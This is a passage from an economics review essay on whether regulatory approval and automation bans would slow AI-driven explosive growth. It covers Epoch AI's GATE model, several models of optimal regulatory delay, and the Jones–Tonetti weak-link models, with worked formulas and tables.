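|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | −0.4 | 3,200 times as much | 320 times |
| 10% | 0.5 | −1 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 10% | 0.33 | −2 | 32 times | 3.2 times |
| 25% | 0.71 | −0.4 | 128 times | 32 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | −1 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 0.33 | −2 | 8 times | 2 times |

These are level effects, so they produce explosive growth only if they arrive quickly. For growth to average 30% a year during the transition, a 100-fold rise has to happen within about 17 years, an eightfold rise within 8 years and a doubling in less than three.

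Assuming that AI does an unlimited amount of each automated task inflates the numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI never added more than nine times the existing input to any task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

A legal ban on automation raises f, the share of tasks left to people. If AI can do 95% of tasks and lawmakers reserve a further 5% for people, f rises from 5% to 10%. At ρ = −1, this cuts the output gain from 400-fold to 100-fold, removing three-quarters of the potential output. A 100-fold gain could still produce explosive growth if it came quickly.

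A ban may also stop workers from changing jobs, because many of the jobs lawmakers might reserve for people require a licence. With f at 10%, the formula assumes that nine-tenths of the workforce retrains for work such as nursing or therapy. If licensing boards admit few newcomers, the gain will be closer to the last column of the table, at least for some years. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call it pessimistic to assume that no workers switch tasks. Workers changing jobs is also central to Erdil's argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast that output would rise a lot even with the worst possible bottlenecks. At σ = 0, with f at 10%, output rises tenfold if workers can change jobs and doesn't rise at all if they can't.

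Rules on products fit the formula less well than bans on automation do. More nurses can treat more patients, but adding workers to a three-year drug trial doesn't make it finish sooner.

Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same reasoning to alignment problems, meaning difficulties in getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. If a language model invents references, a person has to check its work wherever accuracy matters. If people don't trust AI with important decisions, they will keep making those decisions themselves. Some tasks therefore stay manual, and the formula gives the same result whether the cause is a law or a lack of trust. A law has to be enforced, but a company has its own reasons not to use a system it can't trust, so alignment problems could slow AI without any agreement between governments.

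Erdil and Besiroglu draw different conclusions from the same numbers in two parts of their review. With f at 25% and σ at one-third, they find it quite plausible that alignment problems would block explosive growth. In a later passage on customers who prefer human workers, they use the same values to argue that output would still rise roughly tenfold (eightfold by the formula), which would be explosive if it took less than a decade. Whether growth is explosive therefore depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, which the formula does not include.

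### Later judgements

Erdil's view of regulation had changed little by April 2025. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he called regulation the strongest objection and said a 10% to 20% chance of effective global coordination was reasonable. The world has largely avoided human cloning, which he took as evidence that countries can agree to leave a technology alone, though cloning is less valuable than AI and faces stronger taboos. The estimate is within the review's "unlikely" range, but it concerns a worldwide effort to restrict AI, not ordinary product approval.

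Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch AI that year for Mechanize, a start-up that, according to Fortune, aims to automate work. The move gave them a commercial interest in the question. In an October 2025 essay with Barnett, they went much further than the review and called full automation inevitable. They dismissed cloning as a counterexample because its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear, but they allowed that governments may be able to delay AI or regulate its use.

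Epoch AI's Potlogea and Ho also became more confident that explosive growth is possible. In June 2025, after running simulations with *GATE*, they concluded that it could happen in more scenarios than they had thought, but they still advised only moderate confidence. They mention regulation only once, as a possible reason why companies invest far less in AI than is optimal in the model.

By November 2026, Erdil had moved to Google DeepMind. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation and argues that it is too early to pause AI development.

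## Epoch AI's GATE model

Two years after their review of the objections, Erdil and Besiroglu helped build a model that quantifies the argument. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) simulates the world economy year by year from 2025, and anyone can change its settings on Epoch AI's website. It has no regulator, but three of its features could be mistaken for an approval constraint: costs for building quickly, an optional fixed resource, and an option to include investors' doubts.

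### From investment to automated tasks

Each simulated year, a single decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research into better chips and software. The planner divides it to give the average household the most benefit from consumption over time.

Chips and software provide effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The planner uses part of it to train AI, which determines the tasks AI can do, and the rest to run AI, which determines how much of each task gets done. If matching one person at a task takes a certain amount of computing, a thousand times that amount supplies a thousand "digital workers". Their work raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips and research.

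GATE ranks tasks from easiest to hardest. By default, AI can do 10% of them at the start. Beyond a threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of percentage points to that share, until AI can do all the tasks at about 10^36.5 effective FLOP. That is about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of the simulation, although running an AI model for longer can replace part of the training.

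### The production function

*GATE* writes output as

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and F is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. A is productivity, which stays constant. T is the combined labour of people and AI:

T = (average of T_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

T_i is the amount of work that goes into task i. People do all of it until AI becomes capable of the task, and after that, a digital worker counts the same as a person. The default for ρ is −0.65, which makes σ about 0.61, so every task is essential. Epoch AI chose a value near the middle of the range that Erdil and Besiroglu had cited, and other economists use lower values.

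At this setting, partial automation has a limited effect on the level of output. Suppose AI does an unlimited amount of 30% of tasks and everyone moves to the other 70%. T is then only 2.5 times as large as it would be with no automation at all. Rapid growth at that stage has to come from the automated share rising quickly. Each further percentage point would add about 3.7% to T, so growth of 20% a year from this source would take about five points a year, with capital keeping pace. If approval rules let through one point a year, the same source would provide growth of 3.7%. (GATE's digital workers are not unlimited at that stage, so their growing numbers would add something on top.)

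GATE holds productivity constant, so AI in the model invents nothing outside AI itself. The model also has a single final good, which people either consume or invest. It therefore has no new drugs or aircraft that could wait for approval, and no sector subject to approval whose share of spending could grow. Rules on products could matter in GATE only by delaying inputs to its feedback loop, such as factories and data centres.

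### Where regulation appears

The planner can assign digital workers to a task as soon as AI can do it. Firms need no time to adopt the technology, and nobody has to approve it. An approval delay would be easy to add. If f(t) is the share of tasks that AI can do in year t, a delay of d years would restrict digital workers to the share f(t − d).

*GATE* mentions that later versions might include regulation, such as rules against automating occupations like lawyer and judge. The current version lets users cap the size of training runs or tax hardware purchases, which are also rules on AI.

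A cap on training works like a ban on automating the harder tasks. With the default settings, a cap of 10^30 effective FLOP would stop automation at about 40% of tasks, even if the planner ran each model for as long as doing so helped.

When Epoch AI announced GATE, it listed the lack of regulatory frictions among the model's limitations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quoted that announcement in *On not feeling the AGI* and argued that leaving out regulatory, legal and social frictions omitted the most interesting questions. He considers very high growth quite plausible if AI keeps improving and people keep control of it.

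### The adjustment cost

The part of GATE that looks most like a delay is its adjustment cost. To put new capital worth I into service, the planner has to spend

I + a_K × I² / (2K)

The second term is a surcharge for building quickly. As a share of I, it equals a_K/2 times the rate at which the capital stock expands. The default for a_K is one year. If the stock grows by 30% in a year, the surcharge is 15%, or 75% if a_K is five years. (This ignores the replacement of worn-out capital. Five years is also outside the range of 0.5 to 2 that Epoch AI recommends.)

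Although a_K is measured in years, it raises the price the planner pays for new capital and does not delay when that capital starts work. A firm that expects a large enough profit will pay a 75% surcharge, but it cannot pay to shorten a legally required three-year test to one year.

The earlier economy without technological progress shows how much this matters. If growth would be a without any friction, the adjustment cost reduces it to the g that solves

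g + (a_K/2) × g² = a

Erdil and Besiroglu's smoothed lag gives the same equation, with the average lag in place of a_K/2. GATE's default therefore slows this economy as much as an average lag of six months, and its highest recommended setting slows it as much as an average lag of one year. The table compares the frictions when a_K, the average lag and the fixed delay are all the same length.

| Growth without friction | Length | Growth with an adjustment cost | Growth with a smoothed lag | Growth with a fixed delay |
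|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 year | 26.5% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| 30% | 5 years | 20.0% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| 100% | 1 year | 73.2% | 61.8% | 56.7% |
| 100% | 5 years | 46.3% | 35.8% | 26.5% |

a_K would have to be about 15 years in the 30% economy and 21 years in the 100% economy to slow growth as much as a fixed five-year delay does, so no single value of a_K can substitute for a fixed delay. These figures hold the saving rate constant, whereas GATE's planner can change it.

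Epoch AI's documentation overstates the adjustment costs under the model's default setting. In its example, an economy invests as much in one year as its whole capital stock is worth and loses around 70% of that investment to adjustment costs. Under the model's equation, the loss is 27% and the other 73% becomes capital, so the documentation may have swapped the two shares.

Chips have a separate and much steeper adjustment cost. At the default settings, expanding the stock of computing hardware by 30% in a year costs 2.3 times the ordinary price, and doubling it costs ten times. *GATE* bases the time scale for this cost on a survey of 635 chip-factory projects, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. The model thus converts building time into a price. The survey measures time from the start of construction, so it leaves out any earlier wait for permission to build.

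### Towns that refuse data centres

Local opposition can delay or block data centres in ways that a price does not capture. Some American towns and counties have imposed moratoria on new data centres, and others have rejected individual projects. Residents often worry about electricity bills, water use and noise.

In GATE, the planner can always build another data centre by spending enough. A town that bans construction, however, won't allow one at any price. If the developer can build in another town, the ban only adds to the cost, much as an adjustment cost would. If most suitable places refused, their bans would work more like a ceiling on computing power. Because data centres are part of the reinvestment loop, such a ceiling would also slow everything the extra computing would have funded.

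### The fixed factor

By default μ is 0, which removes F from the equation, but users can raise μ to 0.3. F might then represent an agency with limited capacity, since the supply of F never grows.

Even then, F is a weak constraint, because its elasticity of substitution with the other inputs is 1. If μ is 0.3 and both labour and capital increase 100-fold, output rises 25-fold, compared with 100-fold without F. Adding more labour and capital would raise output further, without limit.

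An agency that must approve every product is harder to work around. If σ between F and everything else were 0.5, with F starting at the same 30% share, the 100-fold increase in labour and capital would raise output only 3.3-fold, and further increases would add almost nothing.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025) recommend a change of this kind in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. They were thinking of resources such as beachfront property, which becomes a tighter constraint as everything else becomes abundant. The same change would let F represent a regulator's capacity.

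### Investors who doubt full automation

GATE's planner normally knows in advance that AI will eventually do every task. An optional add-on makes investors uncertain about this. They might, for example, give even odds to automation stopping at 30% of tasks or continuing to 100%. They then invest less until AI passes 30% and they learn that it can go further.

An investor might have such doubts because of regulation, but in the model they are doubts about what AI can do. They always turn out to be too pessimistic, because the true path follows the highest limit that investors consider possible, which is normally full automation. In GATE, expected rules can therefore discourage investment, but no rule ever takes effect.

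A user could work around this by setting the highest automation limit that investors consider to 80%. Epoch AI's documentation explains that automation then stops there, and the user could treat the remaining 20% of tasks as reserved for people by law. By the formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's review, with ρ at −0.65, T could then rise about 60-fold if workers can change tasks and 12-fold if they can't.

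The limit always applies to the hardest tasks, though, while a law may reserve for people work that is easy to automate. All tasks count equally in T, so this difference doesn't change how far T can eventually rise, but a ban on easy tasks would start holding output back sooner.

### Growth in the simulations

Potlogea and Ho reported the main results in June 2025. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth of 30% a year requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had not expected such large effects so long before full automation.

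They then switched on all three of the model's add-ons. The first was investor doubt, with the even odds described above. The second cut the effect of research spending to a tenth, to reflect that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. The third kept all workers in their original tasks. Growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

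None of the add-ons delays the use of AI that already works, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of regulatory approval. They show that GATE still predicts growth with lower investment and with immobile workers.

The default simulation also has world output growing by 23% in 2027, more than seven times the 3.1% expected for 2026. Potlogea and Ho call the 23% figure "far too aggressive to be plausible", and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of it at about one in a thousand.

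Approval rules are probably a minor reason why explosive growth within two years is implausible. Fradkin mentioned clinical trials and housing among the obstacles, but Benzell replied that such growth would need output to rise by about a quarter in the average sector, including among people who mine ore by hand. Two years would be too short for that increase even if no approvals were required.

### The missing investment

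GATE's planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. *GATE* puts the world's gross saving at around 27% of output and major AI firms' 2024 spending at about $200 billion. Investment would have had to rise 125-fold to match the planner's figure, and in 2026 it is still far below it. Epoch AI described a similar result as unrealistic when it released *GATE* in March 2025. One reason it gave was that the model lets software replace people in every task, when many tasks would also need equipment such as robots.

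The planner invests so much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would redirect much of that to AI. Adding investor doubt and the lower returns to research reduces the planner's initial investment only to about 15% of world output.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less. They may expect regulatory barriers to the adoption of AI or heavy taxes on its profits. They may be unsure what it will cost to automate physical work, or reluctant to believe in such an unusual future. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see.

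At GATE's default settings, a payoff that arrives five years late loses 22% of its value if consumption per person is constant. If consumption per person grows by 20% a year, the loss is 82%, because people who expect to be much richer by then have little use for extra income. An investor who expected rapid growth and a five-year wait for approval would therefore have good reason to hold back from investing. However, this calculation assumes that the economy grows rapidly despite the delay, which is less likely if everyone faces the same wait.

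The investment gap can't show how much of the difference comes from regulation, since any of the other explanations would produce the same gap.

### Reviews and Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI published two outside reviews of the model. The economist Ben Golub praised it and recommended publication, but thought some of its predictions might be fragile. One concern was that the model holds ρ constant, although the way people and AI complement each other will probably change as AI improves and may differ across the economy. Golub also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies on investment, and to better justify the form of its adjustment costs.

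The review also raises the possibility of new tasks, such as taking part in medical trials of drugs that AI has developed. This is close to an approval constraint. If AI designs a hundred times as many drugs, testing them in the usual way takes a hundred times as many volunteers, and AI can't replace the volunteers. GATE's list of tasks is fixed, so the model can't include new demand for such work created by AI progress.

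The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, criticised the model as too conservative. Greenblatt argued that it in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people, which might build chip factories sooner or find a way to do without them. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation. If Greenblatt is right, construction times might shrink while legal waiting times stayed the same, so approval would make up a larger share of the remaining delay.

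Benzell and Fradkin had the opposite complaint about the settings. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the website allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030. He wanted a setting for government policies, such as occupational licensing, regulation and safety checks, that would change how quickly computing power turns into automation. This would slow the process throughout, whereas a fixed delay would postpone it.

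Potlogea and Ho accept that no single model can include every bottleneck. But the more bottlenecks they add to make the model's results less extreme, they say, the more they have to ask whether they are forcing it to produce a desired result. This is partly why they made the add-ons optional.

That objection is fair when modellers choose a bottleneck because it lowers the forecast, but it is weaker against approval times, which they can measure without looking at growth. Drug reviews and reactor licences have recorded start and end dates, so a modeller could enter typical waiting times and accept whatever growth rate resulted. It would be harder to decide how those times change once AI greatly increases the number of applications an agency receives or helps it review them.

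## Models in which a regulator chooses how long to wait

In the growth models discussed so far, waiting does only harm. The same is true of some models built to study permits. *A Model for Estimating the Economic Effects of Changes in Permitting Requirements* (Swanson 2026), written for the Congressional Budget Office, treats permit delays and outcomes as random shocks to each project. But regulators impose delays so that they can find out whether something is dangerous before too many people depend on it. A few economists have included that benefit in their models.

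### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, divide the economy into many sectors. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. Every sector using the technology then causes damage each year, and the damage rises with the technology's productivity.

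After a disaster, sectors that had adopted the technology would want to switch back, but some could not. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even once it is clear that they harm learning. A sector does not face this risk until it adopts the technology.

Waiting also provides information. In the model, a dangerous technology eventually causes a disaster, however few sectors use it, so each year without one makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20%, and if it is, the disaster happens after 20 years on average. The chance falls to 8.4% after 20 quiet years and to 3.3% after 40.

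A planner acting for society should let a sector switch once

N − O > p × h × q × [O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1) × N/(r − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, p is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, h is the yearly rate at which the danger, if real, becomes known, and q is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the lifetime loss from being stuck with the new technology, which is the forgone output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. D is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, r is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of O and N.

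Over time the left side grows as the new technology pulls ahead, and p falls. Sectors therefore adopt one after another, starting with those that would do the least damage. Adoption usually speeds up, because each time p halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much damage, and raising the limit from 2 to 4 brings in more sectors than raising it from 1 to 2.

### Why faster growth can justify a longer wait

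Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, that half of the sectors can't switch back, and that the old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The table applies their formula to the steps in between.

| Growth of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted | All have adopted if firms decide |
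|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 | year 31 |
| 3.8% a year | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 | year 40 |

The faster-growing technology is first used earlier because it soon outperforms the old one, but it takes longer to spread to the more dangerous sectors. This is because the present value of permanent damage is its current yearly amount divided by r − g_N, the discount rate minus the growth rate. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that grows by 2.6% a year is worth 71 times its current yearly amount, and damage that grows by 3.8% a year is worth 500 times that amount. The benefits are also worth far more at the higher growth rate, but most of them lie so far in the future that a few years' delay barely reduces them.

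This result depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth means adoption should be faster, though still gradual.

### Firms that adopt too early

A firm gets the benefits of adoption but bears only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, may profit from disinformation that harms democracy. The last column of the table uses Acemoglu and Lensman's example, in which a firm counts only the square root of the damage it does to society. A firm whose sector would cause damage of five times its output acts as if the damage were 2.2 times its output. Firms then finish adopting 12 years too early at the lower growth rate and 19 years too early at the higher one.

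Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order across sectors, if it does little harm to firms in the sectors where it does the most harm to society. A single tax on all use of the technology would slow adoption but leave that order unchanged. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct the order, but the regulator would need to know a lot about the damage in each.

Acemoglu and Lensman's simpler alternative is to let low-damage sectors choose freely and bar the others from using the technology until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone, provided that firms ignore some of the damage in every sector. Because it limits where AI may work, it is a rule on AI. (Narayanan and Kapoor also make a case for slow adoption in safety-critical work.)

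### Testing before release

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can learn only by waiting. The regulator in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) can also require a test. In the paper's 2026 revision, a developer has one new algorithm to sell over two periods. In the first period, the regulator can limit sales to a group of test users. A larger group gives the regulator a better chance of learning how harmful the algorithm is. In the second period, the regulator either approves the algorithm for everyone or withdraws it.

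The downside of testing is the harm that test users are expected to cause themselves and others by using the algorithm, minus what they gain from it. The model includes no fixed cost for laboratories or staff. Testing is worthwhile when an immediate full release would probably do more harm than good, but a good test result could change that judgement. The release must also be reversible; otherwise, the regulator allows or forbids the algorithm at the start.

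Suppose the algorithm is expected to do a net harm of 10 per user, but there is a one-in-five chance that a test would show it to be worth 5 per user. A test on a tenth of the population is certain to settle the question. For smaller tests, the chance of success rises with the square root of the group's size, so a test on 2.5% of the population has a 50% chance. If both periods count equally, the best test covers 2.5% of the population. If the expected harm were 5 per user instead of 10, the best test would cover the full tenth.

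The model is of little use for assessing the harm from delay, because its regulator tests only algorithms that are expected to be harmful on balance. Keeping those algorithms from people outside the test does them no harm on average. Drug regulators, by contrast, require trials even for drugs that look likely to help, so patients go without the likely benefits while they wait.

The policy advice changed between versions. The 2023 version found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, but that cheap testing combined with liability for harm would come close to the best outcome. In the revision, mandatory testing followed by an approval decision achieves the best outcome. Taxes on harm fail in the revision because developers are more optimistic than the regulator about the risks, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic each developer is.

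### Learning by waiting and learning by using

If a harm appears only once many people use a technology, a regulator can't learn about it by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that this can turn the case for delay into a case for faster adoption.

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful. If the chance of harm is 28%, using it for one period has an expected value of −0.12, and a planner who could learn nothing would reject it. If full use would reveal any harm and people could then stop, the planner should adopt the technology at once, because the expected loss of 0.12 in the first period is outweighed by a 72% chance of gaining 1 in the second. If people could not stop, full adoption would have an expected value of −0.24. The planner would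 then do best to let about 43% of users adopt, which is only slightly better than rejecting the technology.

Gans lists drugs and building codes among the areas where testing before sale is common. Such testing works when a product behaves much the same in the laboratory as in the market. It works less well for AI in schools or for a new social media algorithm, because the effects depend on how people change their behaviour. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for most product rules than for many AI rules.

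In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both ways of learning. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period, and it may know more about the dangers than the regulator. They show that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology can scale in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The result still holds if waiting also gives society time to develop remedies, such as vaccines or safety research.

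Such a speed limit affects a firm much like a capacity limit, since both restrict how much the firm can add in a year. The agency can raise a speed limit as soon as the evidence improves, but a capacity limit rises only when the agency can handle more work.

Among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one that the regulator would never have reason to replace later with a better one. This result assumes that the regulator cares only about society's welfare, so it doesn't address Erdil and Besiroglu's point that rivalry between states could push governments to drop their rules.

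### A pause when AI does the research

Unlike these models, Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes AI that speeds up its own development. An AI company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research into better models, and this last research goes faster as the models improve. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI while keeping the delay to any stage of development within 12 months, roughly how long a rival would need to catch up.

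In one policy, the company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path exactly a year late. Because its computing power quadruples during the pause, it needs only an eighth of it for development instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research.

In the main scenario, the most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if the company did no safety research. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months. Development can last 30 months in total, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both goals.

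The year-long pause requires safety research to be at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the pause leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers also lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also cites much lower estimates, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

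Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate under any rule, so the pause postpones AI development without slowing it, even though advances in AI speed up further AI research. In the reinvestment models, a pause that held back AI's use in the economy would also slow the growth of computing power.

### Waiting during explosive growth

Growth models that count the harm from approval delays but not what the regulator learns make approval look worse than it is. How much this matters depends on what is delayed. What the regulator learns may well justify a five-year wait for a drug outside the reinvestment loop. The information would have to be far more valuable to justify the same wait for power stations and chip factories, since a five-year delay on all investment more than halved growth in the earlier example.

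In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, how long the regulator should wait when growth is 30% depends almost entirely on the discount rate. The model requires the discount rate to exceed the new technology's growth rate, since otherwise the future is worth an infinite amount and the planner can't compare policies. If the discount rate is 35% and the other settings are unchanged, every sector should adopt the technology within two years, but if it is 30.2%, full adoption should take about 50 years. Neither rate sensibly describes how much people care about the future, so the model doesn't show that explosive growth calls for an extremely long wait.

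The speed of learning matters more. If dangers came to light after two years on average instead of 20, full adoption in the 2.6% case would take 12 years instead of 43. AI might speed up learning where simulations or faster experiments can expose a danger, but it would help much less with side effects that take ten years to appear in patients.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model may also understate the losses from waiting. It adds up the output of all sectors, which makes them perfect substitutes, so restricting one sector doesn't hold back the others. If hospitals adopt late, the economy loses only what hospitals would have gained. The new technology improves at the same rate however many sectors use it, so a delay never reduces the money available for research.

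The old technology in the model is perfectly safe, and this assumption also favours waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if some risky technology already exists, progress can reduce danger by bringing solutions sooner and making society rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

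None of these models includes a queue of applications waiting for review. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner decides about every sector at once and at no cost, and Guerreiro and colleagues' regulator has a single algorithm to review. An agency learns nothing about a product while its application sits unread in a queue.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a shortage of reviewers who enforce rules rather than approve products. When AI flags possible violations and people have to check each one, more flags can lead to congestion instead of better enforcement. False alarms then matter as much as how intensively the AI looks for violations, because each one takes up a reviewer's time.

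## Weak-link models from Aghion, Jones and Jones to Jones and Tonetti

A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. Regulatory review could be one if an agency's reviewers can't keep up. Aghion, Jones and Jones introduced weak links to the economics of AI in a paper that circulated in 2017 and was published in 2019. According to Jones and Tonetti, that paper's model keeps the productivity of machines and people constant at each task and simply assumes the pace at which machines take over tasks. Bottlenecks may limit how much automation raises growth, but growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research.

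The idea is older. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an "O-ring" theory of economic development, partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, as Conversable Economist recounts, so better engines would not have saved it.

Jones and Tonetti's 2026 model keeps the weak links, fits them to American data and explains why automation speeds up or slows down.

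### Slow people and fast machines

Jones and Tonetti write output as

Y = Z × (sum over all tasks of α_i × Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i = m_i × K_i + h_i × L_i

Y_i is the amount of task i done, and α_i is the task's importance. K_i and L_i are the machines and workers assigned to it, m_i and h_i are their respective productivities, and Z covers everything else that affects productivity. Machines can fully replace people within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, about half the default in Epoch AI's GATE model.

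Jones and Tonetti take their value for σ, 0.3, from a survey of estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Some recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7, but they treat such figures as upper limits because firms also use machines for new tasks when machines get cheaper, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than tasks are. They also note that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen.

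A firm hands a task to machines once they do it more cheaply than people. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the speed of machines. Productivity growth is therefore

people's improvement and other sources + machines' share of income × machines' lead over people

For American private business since 1950, the first term is about −0.1% a year, machines' share is 35%, and their lead is 3.6 percentage points a year. Together these give the actual productivity growth of 1.2% a year.

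Jones and Tonetti also work out what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that almost no income went to machines, and improving the machines further would have added very little.

Although Jones and Tonetti don't describe it this way, the exercise works like a law that allows better machines but bars them from new work, so it gives a rough estimate of the economic loss such an extremely broad rule would have caused. The figure falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and exceeds 100% at σ = 0.5. The exercise also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly with far fewer uses for them.

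The data on automation are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many of those tasks machines did in each decade. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the weakest part of their results.

### If some tasks became free

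Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. With σ below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with infinite output adds zero to the sum in the production function. In a competitive market, each task's part of that sum equals its share of total cost. If the free tasks had a cost share of s, the sum therefore falls to 1 − s of its old value, and output rises by a factor of

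(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the result for several values of s and σ.

| Cost share of the free tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

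Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so at σ = 0.3 unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at half of all wages, accounts for about a third of GDP. Making all of it free would raise output by 19%. (They print 18%, but their formula gives 19%.)

Charles Jones has since used a less favourable example, reported by Conversable Economist, in which AI replaces cognitive labour worth half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19%. That result fits σ = 0.2.

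The formula assumes that workers outside the free tasks stay where they are. It is the same as Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for the case in which workers can't change jobs, except that it uses cost shares instead of the number of tasks. If all the labour that AI displaced from cognitive work moved into the remaining human tasks and was just as productive there, output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Capital would then be the scarce input, and investment could add more of it over time.

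### When automation also produces ideas

To turn these level effects into growth rates, Jones and Tonetti add research. The stock of ideas, Q, follows

dQ/dt ∝ R × Q^(−2)

where R is research spending, a fixed share of output. The negative exponent means that ideas get harder to find. Each 1% increase in Q makes people about 0.5% more productive at their tasks. It makes machines about 4% more productive if they improve as they have in American business generally, and about 10% more productive if they improve as they have in the computer industry.

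Research uses the same goods and services as the rest of the economy, so machines that take over a task in production also make research cheaper. More ideas lead to better machines, which take over more tasks and raise output. The higher output then pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

They run the model with both rates of machine improvement. They also try three scenarios, because nobody knows whether machines will eventually do everything. In the first, machines take over every task by some date. In the second, people always keep 3% of tasks. The third falls between these, with the human share shrinking continually but never reaching zero.

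| | Machines improve as in past business | Machines improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later on | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines take over every task | Explodes, but not within 75 years | Income infinite before 2060 |
| If the human share shrinks towards zero | Rises very slowly towards 19% | Income infinite before 2060 |
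| If people always keep 3% of tasks | Falls in the end to about 0.5% | Falls in the end to about 0.5% |

The 0.5% is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their tasks. Once machines do the other 97% of the work almost without limit, only the human tasks hold output back, so output per person grows as fast as people improve. (The paper's formula for long-run growth gives an even lower figure, 0.2%, because research spending also grows more slowly by then.)

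If past patterns continue, all three endings give nearly the same income for the next 75 years. In 2060, people would be only 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. A lasting limit on automation would therefore barely show in the growth figures until the economy came close to it.

The long-run result for the middle ending depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly the loop feeds itself:

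Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + θ × machines' share of income / people's share of income)

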